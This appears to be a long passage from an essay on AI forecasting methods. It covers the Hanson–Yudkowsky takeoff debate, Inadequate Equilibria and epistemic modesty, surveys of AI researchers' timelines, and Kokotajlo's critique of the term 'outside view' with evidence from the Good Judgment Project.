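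Hanson made his best causal reply in a 2010 post, *Is the City-ularity Near?*. He argued that the land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city was organised, yet nobody feared that a genius would discover a theory of cities, build a vastly better city and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have got a great many details right, and each change affects many other parts. Hanson thought minds were like cities in this way and would improve gradually.

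### When an untested abstraction may override a tested one

*The Weak Inside View* uses Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as its main example. The trend had held for decades, and Yudkowsky would not have bet against extending it from 2008 to 2015. He objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent engineers, because human engineers had produced it by thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over, he thought progress ought to outpace the trend, though he would not say by how much.

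His rule was that a causal argument may override a trend when it concerns the causes that produced the trend, those causes are about to change, and the support strongly favors one conclusion. He wondered how often such arguments had beaten trends, and could not think of a historical case.

One reader of *The Weak Inside View* doubted that the example was lopsided. They argued that engineers already used computers to design chips, and that each generation needed more machine help to keep the same pace because the easy improvements were gone. The reader added that companies that planned around Moore's law had succeeded, while those that planned for faster or slower progress had failed. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know how to take the disagreement further. Another reader complained that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong.

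Hanson was less attached to his trend than Yudkowsky's criticism suggests. He thought there was between a one-in-four and a one-in-two chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he also rejected the contrast between "deep" causes and "surface" similarities. An abstraction leaves out some details to emphasise others, and its usefulness depends on its purpose. For example, a hammer's colour matters to someone hanging it on a wall but not to someone carrying it. Hanson claimed that economists' abstractions about innovation and growth were suited to forecasting AI, and that AI resembled farming and industry in those terms.

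Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that people choose such categories by picturing causes. For example, someone who says that volume and mass determine how hard a tool is to carry will add shape as soon as anyone mentions a ten-foot pin. He wanted Hanson to spell out the causal picture he had used to group farming, industry and AI together.

In December, in *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson stated as a general rule his preference for abstractions that have already worked on familiar subjects. For example, he would test prediction markets on the many available short-range questions before judging them by their forecasts for the next century. Growth economists had spent decades checking their abstractions against data and against one another, whereas Yudkowsky had come up with most of his himself.

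Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have helped anyone foresee the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas tested before there were humans. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

The next day, Yudkowsky gave his strongest answer in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He argued that several abstractions can fit the same past equally well and then diverge. Moore's law, for example, could relate computing power to the calendar, to the money invested in it, or to the amount of thinking that researchers do. Past records do little to separate these versions, because time, money and research all increased together. The versions give different forecasts once computers do the research, and a forecaster can't choose among them by how well they fit past data.

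Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would have continued at the same pace if computers had been able to run human-equivalent researchers in 1970. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written. Yudkowsky read it and found that machine workers in the model became cheaper over time but never faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson answered that he had used the simplest standard model of growth, in which productivity rises with practice.

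A change in the causes is a reason to trust the old abstraction less, but it doesn't make the new one reliable. Yudkowsky's rule also supports less than he wanted it to. The case that much faster researchers would speed up progress is about as lopsided as such arguments get, but it is also consistent with Hanson's forecast of an economy doubling every few weeks. A takeoff in hours or weeks inside one project depends on further claims about diminishing returns and the difficulty of sharing improvements, and the arguments for and against those claims were much more evenly balanced.

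### Growth models after the debate

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It frames the dispute as one about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to build faster hardware or better algorithms. The paper considers possible evidence, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as curves and state which curves it thinks are inconsistent with history. This was a partial concession to Hanson, since it would test Yudkowsky's abstractions against past data. But the paper set out a research programme and did not produce a tested model of takeoff.

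In 2020 David Roodman, an economic researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, another extrapolation from the long history of growth, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Hanson's model has separate modes with steady growth inside each, whereas in Roodman's the growth rate tends to rise continuously as the economy gets larger, subject to random shocks.

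A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before and the latest took 20 years, the next takes 14 years, the one after that 9.8, and all future doublings fit into about 47 years (14 ÷ 0.3). Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. He did not take this prediction literally, and thought it showed that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources. But he thought the history made another great acceleration plausible, with AI as the most likely cause.

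Roodman called his approach an outside view, although strictly speaking it is trend extrapolation. Hanson had tried a simpler curve of the same family in 1998. It reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by an average of 10%, compared with under 2% for his growth modes. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted another such curve to world population, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Roodman's version includes random shocks, which allow for some departure from the curve, but growth in recent decades has been slower than it would predict. Like Hanson's modes, it has only one economy, so it can't show whether the gains go to one project or to thousands.

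### The 2008 expectations and AI in 2026

Neither man foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. They discussed emulated brains and hand-coded programs. Developers instead built large neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, and trained them on enormous amounts of text and other data. Hanson had guessed that emulation would come first, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

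Yudkowsky had gone further and ridiculed neural networks. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he wrote that building one and expecting it to think was like "science by voodoo doll", and that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how their algorithm would produce intelligence. A later reader commented that this had aged poorly. Yudkowsky was right that resembling a brain does not guarantee intelligence, and the networks of 2008 were weak. But developers later built capable models without the explanation he thought they needed. His causal argument about the inner workings of AI failed, and the surface similarity to brains turned out to be a useful clue.

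| Expectation in 2008 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson: success in programming AI directly is many decades away | General-purpose models write software, prove theorems and finish long office tasks |
| Hanson: no single project pulls far ahead | Several companies have models of similar ability |
| Hanson: after the next transition, the economy doubles within weeks | World growth has not visibly accelerated |
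| Yudkowsky: an AI that can replace people in one demanding job can learn many others | The strongest models are general |
| Yudkowsky: AI projects can't easily share improvements | Developers copy methods, reuse published models and train on other models' output |
| Yudkowsky: researchers are unlikely to push AI smoothly up to average human ability | They have done this across a wide range of tasks |

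Yudkowsky was therefore closer to right about how general AI would be, and Hanson about how widely it would spread. The smooth rise also resembles the gradual takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano later predicted. Yudkowsky had said in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that such a rise was possible but would count against him to some degree.

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that researchers should not be able to push an AI somewhat past the level of a very smart human and see it keep improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. AI models now outdo experts at some tasks and do a growing share of AI research, but people still direct the work. If this continues while the models become broadly superhuman, Yudkowsky's theory fails by his own standard. He expected the explosion only once AI could do AI theory as well as people can, so its absence so far is weaker evidence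 against him.

Yudkowsky claimed a win in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players of the board game Go after playing against itself for a few days. He wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Hanson had the stronger argument when the evidence was a single board game, but his reply is much harder to apply to the general-purpose models that followed.

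Hanson's own forecasts became more cautious just as AI improved. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that it usually makes sense to wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before working on it. According to AI Impacts' summary, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and on an outside view he saw no difference between the current boom and earlier ones. Those earlier booms were a poor reference class. His growth modes, which he still uses, allowed for a much earlier transition. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post, again predicts a transition within roughly a century, after which the economy doubles every month or faster.

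Critics have also examined Yudkowsky's track record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology, and that he has not obviously learned from these mistakes. Its author accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone else, and later said that a second version of the post would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to him or defend it more explicitly.

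## The 2017 dispute over trusting one's own model against expert opinion

In late 2017 Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when people can expect to know better than the experts. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), published in the same weeks, argued that they hardly ever can. Both wrote for rationalists and for effective altruists, who try to figure out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The dispute mattered for AI because surveys of researchers gave later dates for human-level AI than many rationalists did.

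### The outside view as a reason to distrust models

In *Blind Empiricism* (2017), a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky complains that people he knew had turned a correction for over-optimistic plans into a reason to avoid detailed reasoning altogether. He says they took Tetlock's results to mean that having any theory was unsafe.

In one of his examples, Yudkowsky had asked to see the code for AI experiments before hearing the results, so that he could test himself by predicting them. A supporter of his research institute objected, apparently thinking that he wanted to predict instead of experimenting. Yudkowsky thought skill at predicting results would be vital with smarter-than-human AI, because a failed experiment might then kill the people running it.

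Another example is a company founder whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes". The founder expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky pointed out that Snowshoes had different uses from that industry's product, and asked how many people would benefit from switching to Snowshoes. The founder thought this was too close to fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that a company would struggle to reach even the average size if its founder had no idea why anyone would buy the product.

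Yudkowsky warned that his accounts were unfair to the people involved, and one reader asked why he hadn't spent an hour checking with them. Another reader, Sarah Constantin, defended the founder because she thought it was reasonable not to bet a company on a chain of reasoning that he didn't trust and perhaps couldn't follow.

Yudkowsky still recommended the outside view for cases with similar causes, as he had in 2010. For other cases he wanted people to build a model, use it to make a prediction and drop the model if the prediction failed. He admitted that most people are bad at the last step. For them, avoiding big theories might be safer.

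### When a system of experts can be beaten

The book uses a test from economics to judge when someone can beat the experts. Yudkowsky asks who would gain by correcting a mistake, and whether that person is free to do it. Thousands of well-paid traders can profit from any error in a large company's share price, so an amateur who thinks they have found one is probably wrong. He calls such a price efficient, meaning that nobody can predict the average direction of its next change.

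Someone who thinks a house is overpriced can refuse to buy it but has no practical way to bet against it. House prices can therefore stay too high even when many people know they are. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable. He calls a system inadequate when easy improvements don't get made because the people who could make them have no reason to.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to his wife's severe winter depression, which a standard lightbox had not relieved. He put up 130 bright bulbs in their apartment. He had found no study of this treatment, but he doubted that researchers had enough incentive to try it, so he took the lack of a study as only weak evidence against it. Her symptoms mostly went away. This was one patient without a control, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably.

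He thought a person might substantially improve on a field's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, but could often pick the right side in a dispute between experts. He compared picking a side to predicting which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it.

The test is easy to abuse, because almost every institution has some bad incentives. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and described one of his own mistakes. He had doubted that theoretical physicists could reliably predict a new kind of particle, so he made a $25 bet at even odds that nobody would find the Higgs boson, and lost.

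### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example was his belief that Japan's central bank had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Several economists, including the blogger Scott Sumner, had made a convincing case against the bank's policy.
2. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could create yen. A costly mistake could therefore persist.
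3. Investors could not profit from noticing the mistake, because share prices already reflected it.
4. An informed amateur could therefore side with the critics without supposing that everyone else had overlooked easy money.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real output then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of falling output, and took this as confirmation of his view. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. He saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also did not stay near the bank's 2% target, at least until 2022.

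A graph can't show what would have happened under the old policy, but the bank later estimated it. investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024) reports the result as a GDP gain of 1.3% to 1.8%. If that is an average yearly gain, it comes to $65–90 billion a year in an economy of roughly $5 trillion, and would take 11 to 15 years to add up to one trillion. An earlier paper for the same review, covered in Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024), found that the policy had raised inflation by up to 0.7 percentage points on average. The bank was judging its own record in both cases, but it also admitted failures. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024), in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, report that it found side effects such as a distorted bond market.

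Supporters of the policy point to other benefits. Project Syndicate's *Japan's Giant of Central Banking* credits Kuroda with a much stronger labour market. Sumner also thought the policy had raised output, but thought the figure of trillions was too high. Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that the bank had never created enough money to test his claim fully. If so, he was wrong to present the results as a success.

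Yudkowsky probably chose the better side, but he exaggerated the stakes and misreported the evidence that was supposed to prove him right. The example is also a poor test of modesty, because Nobel laureates had criticised the bank too, so someone who deferred to economists outside it could have reached the same conclusion.

### Lewis's case for modesty

Epistemic modesty is the policy of giving one's own reasoning no more weight than that of comparable or better-informed people. Lewis defends a strong form of it, in five steps:

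1. Equally good judges should meet in the middle. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have heard each other's reasons and are equally reliable. An outsider with no other information would say 60%, and Adam and Beatrice have no better grounds for favouring themselves.
2. They should not then adjust the answer for their own reasons. Adam's 80% already sums up what he noticed about the leaves, so moving back towards it would count the leaves twice.
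3. More judges are better. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. With 100 judges it is a tenth of one judge's error.
4. Better judges deserve more weight. Someone with a sundial who can see an atomic clock should use the clock, and should not average the two.
5. People should therefore find the relevant experts and believe them if they agree. If the experts disagree, nobody should be confident of any answer.

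Lewis notes an exception to the first step. Averaging works badly when people hold different pieces of the evidence and their estimates reveal what those pieces are. Suppose two people want to know whether two coins both landed heads. Each sees a different coin, sees heads, and announces a probability of 50%. Both can now be certain of two heads, because either would have announced zero on seeing tails. Averaging their estimates would leave them at 50%.

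The third step is hard in practice because people who defer to one another stop being independent. If Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% and Charlie then forms his own estimate of 40%, the three announced figures average 60%, while the original estimates (80%, 40% and 40%) average 53%. Lewis's solution is for people to keep two numbers, one for how things look to them and another for what they believe after considering everyone else's views. They can discuss the first and act on the second. This also answers the complaint that universal deference would leave nobody to discover anything new.

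### People who think they are exceptions

Most people who think they have refuted the experts are wrong, so Lewis asks anyone making such a claim how they are better. Showing that economists are biased or forecast badly is not enough, since an amateur may have the same faults and know less. Someone with a new argument can show it to the experts and see whether it changes their minds. Lewis thinks that even the best contrarians, though right more often than chance, are wrong more often than not.

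Yudkowsky thought this kind of reasoning ignored evidence. He supposed that about a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming, but thought a reader of his book should not conclude that they have a one-in-three chance of being asleep, because they have other evidence to use. Similarly, he thought someone who has practised avoiding known biases should not judge themselves only by the average person who claims to reason well.

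Yudkowsky's objection defeats a cruder rule than the one Lewis proposed, because Lewis gives more weight to people with evidence of better judgment. The two were not always arguing about the same position. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter worried that readers would assume Yudkowsky was attacking only the strong version of modesty that Lewis defended.

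Both men could be partly right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 5% of people who reject an expert consensus are correct, and that 60% of those who are correct can point to bad incentives that explain the experts' mistake, but so can 20% of those who are wrong. A dissenter with such an explanation then has about a 14% chance of being right (0.03 ÷ 0.22). That is nearly triple the original 5%, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the dissenter is still probably wrong.

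The real percentages are unknown. Lewis relied on his impression of well-known contrarians, and Yudkowsky relied on a few cases from his own life. Neither carried out the count of past disputes that Hanson had suggested in 2009.

### Deference and the choice of peers

Lewis treats base rates, appeals to an outside view and disagreement with other people as parts of modesty, because all of them involve treating the thinker as a member of a group and judging how reliable that group is. But deferring to experts on AI doesn't by itself provide an outside view, just as deference wouldn't have provided one for Kahneman's curriculum team. An average of 300 researchers' dates for advanced AI may be an average of 300 inside views. It becomes part of an outside view only when someone checks how often such researchers' forecasts on similar questions have come true, which nobody can yet do for forecasts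 about AI several decades ahead.

Deference has its own version of the reference class problem. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The questioner has to decide whether this is a question about explosives or about physics, which already requires some understanding of how the new bomb would work. Lewis admits the exercise starts to look "increasingly insider-view-esque".

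He suggests checking whether the two groups have talked, and which of them changed its mind. Another clue is the decision of a third party with access to both, such as the American government's decision to pay for the bomb. These checks help when one group has information the other lacks. They are less useful for AI timelines, where machine learning researchers, economists and full-time forecasters can read much the same evidence and still disagree.

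### What researchers expected of AI

In the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asked whether the near absence of academic work on AI safety before 2015 meant that there was nothing useful to do. He answered no, because academics follow grants and citations. The same argument about incentives gives some reason to doubt researchers' timelines, since no one builds a career on accurate forecasts for 2060. But rationalists had no better feedback on such forecasts. Yudkowsky said he had recently lost a bet to a friend who expected faster progress on certain measures of AI.

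In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several co-authors surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yudkowsky's 2010 estimate had peaked between 2030 and 2050.

Lewis's rule did not require anyone to adopt 2061 as their forecast, because the researchers disagreed so much. Those from Asia expected the milestone in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. Their answers also depended on the wording. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds of it happening within about 120 years, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Following the rule in 2017 therefore meant being very uncertain about the date, which was consistent with many of the rationalists' forecasts.

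| Survey of AI researchers | Even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date for automating every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, but was still 69 years later than the date for every task.

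The fall in researchers' dates favours the rationalists who had expected it. Lewis had conceded that modest people are slow to change their minds because they wait for their peers to do so first. But a single large revision is limited evidence and does not show that the earliest forecasts were right.

Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans still differ by decades depending on which experts are asked. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Amodei sees unreleased models, but he also has a company to promote. In a forecasting survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The participants were about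 right on AI test scores in 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* loosely describes them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so people who already expected such AI soon may have been more likely to take part.

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, which should eventually give the experts a track record. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first presented one early result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' estimate of the share of the panel that would later say the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

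The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer round of forecasts. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4-hour tasks. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests the experts again underestimated the pace of progress, although 80% success is a stricter standard than often finishing a task.

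## Kokotajlo's 2021 proposal to stop saying "outside view"

In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo began a post with an argument he had heard about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Nobody has ever seen AGI take off, the argument went, so anyone trying to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases to learn from, and there had been no AGI takeoffs.

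Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, asked readers to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and to name the method they were using instead. Rationalists "taboo" a word by making the same point without it or its synonyms, a practice named after a party game in which players get their teammates to guess a word without saying it. Yudkowsky recommended this in the Sequences for arguments that depend on what a word means. For example, two people may disagree about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. If they stop saying "sound", they may find that one means vibrations in the air, the other means the experience of hearing, and they agree about what happens in the forest. People normally taboo a word for one conversation, but Kokotajlo wanted readers to give up these terms permanently.

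### What people meant by the two terms

Kokotajlo drew up two lists from his memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people, and he included his own habits.

| Called an outside view | Called an inside view |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A model of how the parts of a system work |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for choosing that one |
| Deferring to many people, as in a survey or a market | Deferring to a few trusted people |
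| Averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | Using any model at all |
| Shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias | Imagining the future in detail and trusting the resulting intuition |
| Doubting a claim because it sounds weird | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Calling something unlikely "on priors", before looking at the evidence | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines |

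Only the first entry on the left matches what Kahneman and Tversky described, and Kokotajlo felt that perhaps 20% of the uses he heard involved a reference class. Cotra's model is on both lists because people compared it with different things. It looks detailed next to a simple extrapolation of economic growth, but detached next to trusting the head of an AI company. Kokotajlo accepted that something might connect the items on each list, but he thought he could rearrange them into several other pairs of lists that made at least as much sense.

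Kokotajlo's main complaint was that other methods called "outside view" got credit for what psychologists had shown about reference classes, which is that they can correct people's biases. For example, people would say that their friends were biased towards expecting AI soon, so they would move their own forecast later "on the outside view". When Arup corrected the budget for Edinburgh's tram, it based the size of the correction on the overruns of past rail projects. People who adjust their AI forecasts this way guess the size, and nobody checks for biases that push the other way.

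A made-up example shows what his more specific terms add. Suppose someone says, "On the outside view, AI is unlikely to do most office work by 2040." This could mean any of the following:

- Reference class forecasting: "I found 30 inventions that people expected to replace office workers within 20 years, and one of them did."
- Trend extrapolation: "Output per worker has grown slowly for decades, and I expect that to continue."
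- Deference: "Most of the economists I read don't expect it."
- Bias correction: "My friends are excited about AI, so I added ten years to my own estimate."
- Anti-weirdness heuristic: "It sounds like science fiction."

The first version has a base rate of about 3%, and a listener can ask to see the 30 inventions. A listener to the second can ask why the speaker chose output per worker over AI test scores, which have risen much faster. The economists in the third may have a record of past forecasts to check. The last two give no evidence about AI or earlier technologies, but the original sentence made them sound as well supported as the first.

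### The Good Judgment Project's training experiments

Kokotajlo had once been enthusiastic about the outside view. Kokotajlo (2019) concluded in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for AI Impacts, that people should use it far more than they naturally would. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and the team randomly assigned some of them to a short training course.

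*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament and 199 questions. The first year had two training courses, each about 45 minutes long. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average existing estimates, extend trends and beware of overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and keep their probabilities consistent. Both courses improved accuracy, and probability training helped more.

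*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed people who forecast alone over all four years. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

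| Year | Average score without training | With probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A person who is 70% sure of every yes-or-no answer and right 70% of the time scores 0.42, while someone who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time scores about 0.38. That is a good improvement for less than an hour of training, but it still leaves a lot of error.

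The course changed over the years and always taught several things together, so one cannot tell from the gains how much reference classes contributed. The most direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles from the course they had used for each forecast. Of 6,714 explanations, 580 cited comparison classes, another name for reference classes. These forecasts had an average standardised error of 0.17, against 0.37 for forecasts with no principle ticked. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better accuracy.

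This was a correlation, because the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. Kokotajlo suspected that questions with a good comparison class might be easier. The researchers standardised scores by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same question, which should remove part of that problem. But people who use comparison classes may also be better forecasters in other ways. Chang and colleagues said it would go too far to conclude that the other principles played no role.

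Three other results make it harder to credit the outside view with most of the gain. Among people working alone in the first year, scenario training, which taught them to look for causes and imagine how events might unfold, improved scores by 11%, about as much as probability training did. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, which explained some of their advantage in certain years. Finally, Mellers and colleagues found that the course helped throughout a question's life in the first year, and clearly helped only in the middle of it in the second. If the course had worked mainly by giving people a base rate to start from, it should have helped most when a question was new.

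AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary page that accompanied the 2019 review, lists 15 things associated with good forecasting, roughly in order of importance and confidence. Using the outside view ranks twelfth, well below past performance, time spent thinking and the training course as a whole.

Kokotajlo's charge of borrowed prestige is therefore fair for some methods on his list and unfair for others. The course taught people to average estimates and extend trends, so its success supports those methods too. Simple extrapolations also beat every group of humans in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. In 2019 Kokotajlo cited that result as strong evidence for the outside view, using the term in the loose way he complained about two years later. But neither training study tested whether people forecast better by distrusting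 claims that sound weird, or by shifting their estimates on a hunch. The charge also partly applies to reference classes, because the experiments never tested them separately from the rest of the course.

### Tetlock's recipe

Kokotajlo also objected to a popular method of forecasting AI, in which people took some outside views, added an inside view if they felt expert enough, and averaged everything with weights chosen by intuition. He said this was not Tetlock's advice. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's own review had summarised Tetlock's advice as starting with the outside view and then adjusting it using the inside view, which sounds much the same.

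Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock's full procedure differs from the popular recipe. Tetlock's forecasters first break a question into parts, which already takes some understanding of how its subject works. They look for reference classes for the parts, adjust cautiously, seek other perspectives, and repeat the process until it stops helping, then combine the results. Tetlock also tells everyone to make the adjustment, while in the popular recipe only experts do.

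The order might matter when forecasting a new kind of AI chip, for example. No reference class fits the whole project, but there are plenty for how long it takes to build a factory or get a permit. Forecasters can use those base rates if they break the question up, rather than relying only on an outside view of the chip, which may be a poor comparison.

Kokotajlo had called the popular recipe "bogus" but later withdrew the word. He thought the recipe was probably better than intuition alone, since it makes people think about a question for longer. But he doubted that sorting methods into "outside" and "inside" helped any more than sorting them some other way. The training experiments can't settle this, because none compared the two recipes.

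### From months to decades

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest in the first two years stayed open for 418 days. Forecasting AI in 2050 means looking about a hundred times further ahead than the average question required. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that, in his earlier study, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance five years out.

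The shorter range also let forecasters learn from many results, which matters because even a sound base rate often looks wrong on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

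Someone who had stayed at 20% would have scored 1.28 (0.8² + 0.8²). But the teams were right to lower their estimates as the time left for a clash shrank. Their method looks good over 199 questions, even though it looks bad on this one. The arrival of AGI is a single question, so a forecaster could be decades off with an excellent method or get the year right with a terrible one.

The tournament does offer some support for using reference classes on harder problems. People who did well on one type of question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post added that every political question also belongs to many reference classes, and that forecasters chose among them by intuition and still did well enough to show that reference class tennis doesn't always prevent good forecasts. Kokotajlo agreed. But forecasters in the tournament regularly learned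 how their choices had turned out, and that feedback isn't available to people choosing a reference class for AGI.

### Replies to the proposal

Yudkowsky predicted that the ban would fail because people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting" and claim the same authority. He proposed calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. This rule turned his 2010 point about homework assignments into a test anyone could apply. Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his list of recommended terms and hoped that the words "reference class" would at least prompt listeners to ask which class and why.

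Yudkowsky's rule is useful, but a class made of very different cases passes it easily, because almost anything fits among them. Hanson's two great transitions, to farming and to industry, are very unlike each other, and AI might be no more different from either. His class could therefore pass and still be of little use for forecasting AI. Another reader objected that the rule draws a distinction of degree rather than kind. Even a forecast of when someone will finish this year's Christmas shopping assumes that this year will be like the others, although that assumption is much safer than any about AGI.

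Another commenter gave the fullest defence of the old term, using it for any reasoning based on statistics or similar cases that doesn't depend much on a causal model. This definition covers even distrust of weird claims. If a stranger's flyer says that politicians are hoarding quantum particles that help treat cancer, a reader can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because nearly all strange claims on flyers are false.

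This commenter thought people needed the broad category as a check on overconfidence. Causal arguments are more interesting to make, show off expertise, and don't force people to face how little they can predict. Rough statistical reasoning might therefore be better than the usual alternative, even if it is unreliable.

The commenter's example was an argument for short timelines. AI systems supposedly had about as much computing power as an insect's brain and behaved about as intelligently as an insect, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched the human brain's computing power. But clever people had been comparing machines to insects for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had roughly reached insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison for later machines. This history suggested that people who expected computers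 to resemble insects could easily find a resemblance.

Another reader replied that Bostrom's line was probably a quip, and that his larger claim, that early AI had failed because computers were too small, had turned out well. The first commenter accepted some of this and said that more careful comparisons would deserve less suspicion. Later progress in AI also supports the reply. An outside view exposed the insect comparison as weak evidence, but the expectation that AI would become much more capable as computing power grew has held up fairly well. The first commenter also acknowledged that many people arguably underreacted to COVID-19 because they relied too heavily on what they called an outside view.

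Kokotajlo replied that he liked reference classes, trends and analogies, and agreed that people underrate some of them. He wanted to discuss each method separately, because defending them as a group lets the weaker methods benefit from the reputation of the stronger ones. Separating them seems right when someone is examining a particular forecast. The broad term is still a useful reminder to look for past cases at all, and his critics mostly valued it for that.

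One reader defended the remark about takeoff that had prompted the post. The reader argued that if nobody has seen a takeoff, people lack a reliable model of it even more than they lack similar cases. Kokotajlo answered that models can work in completely new situations, as when engineers landed people on the Moon by modelling the flight, without a reference class of Moon landings. But the engineers understood the physics and had tested much of the equipment on earlier flights. Unlike AGI in 2021, the Moon landing resembled the bridge in Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue, a new design made of well-understood parts.

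### Manheim's case for several outside views

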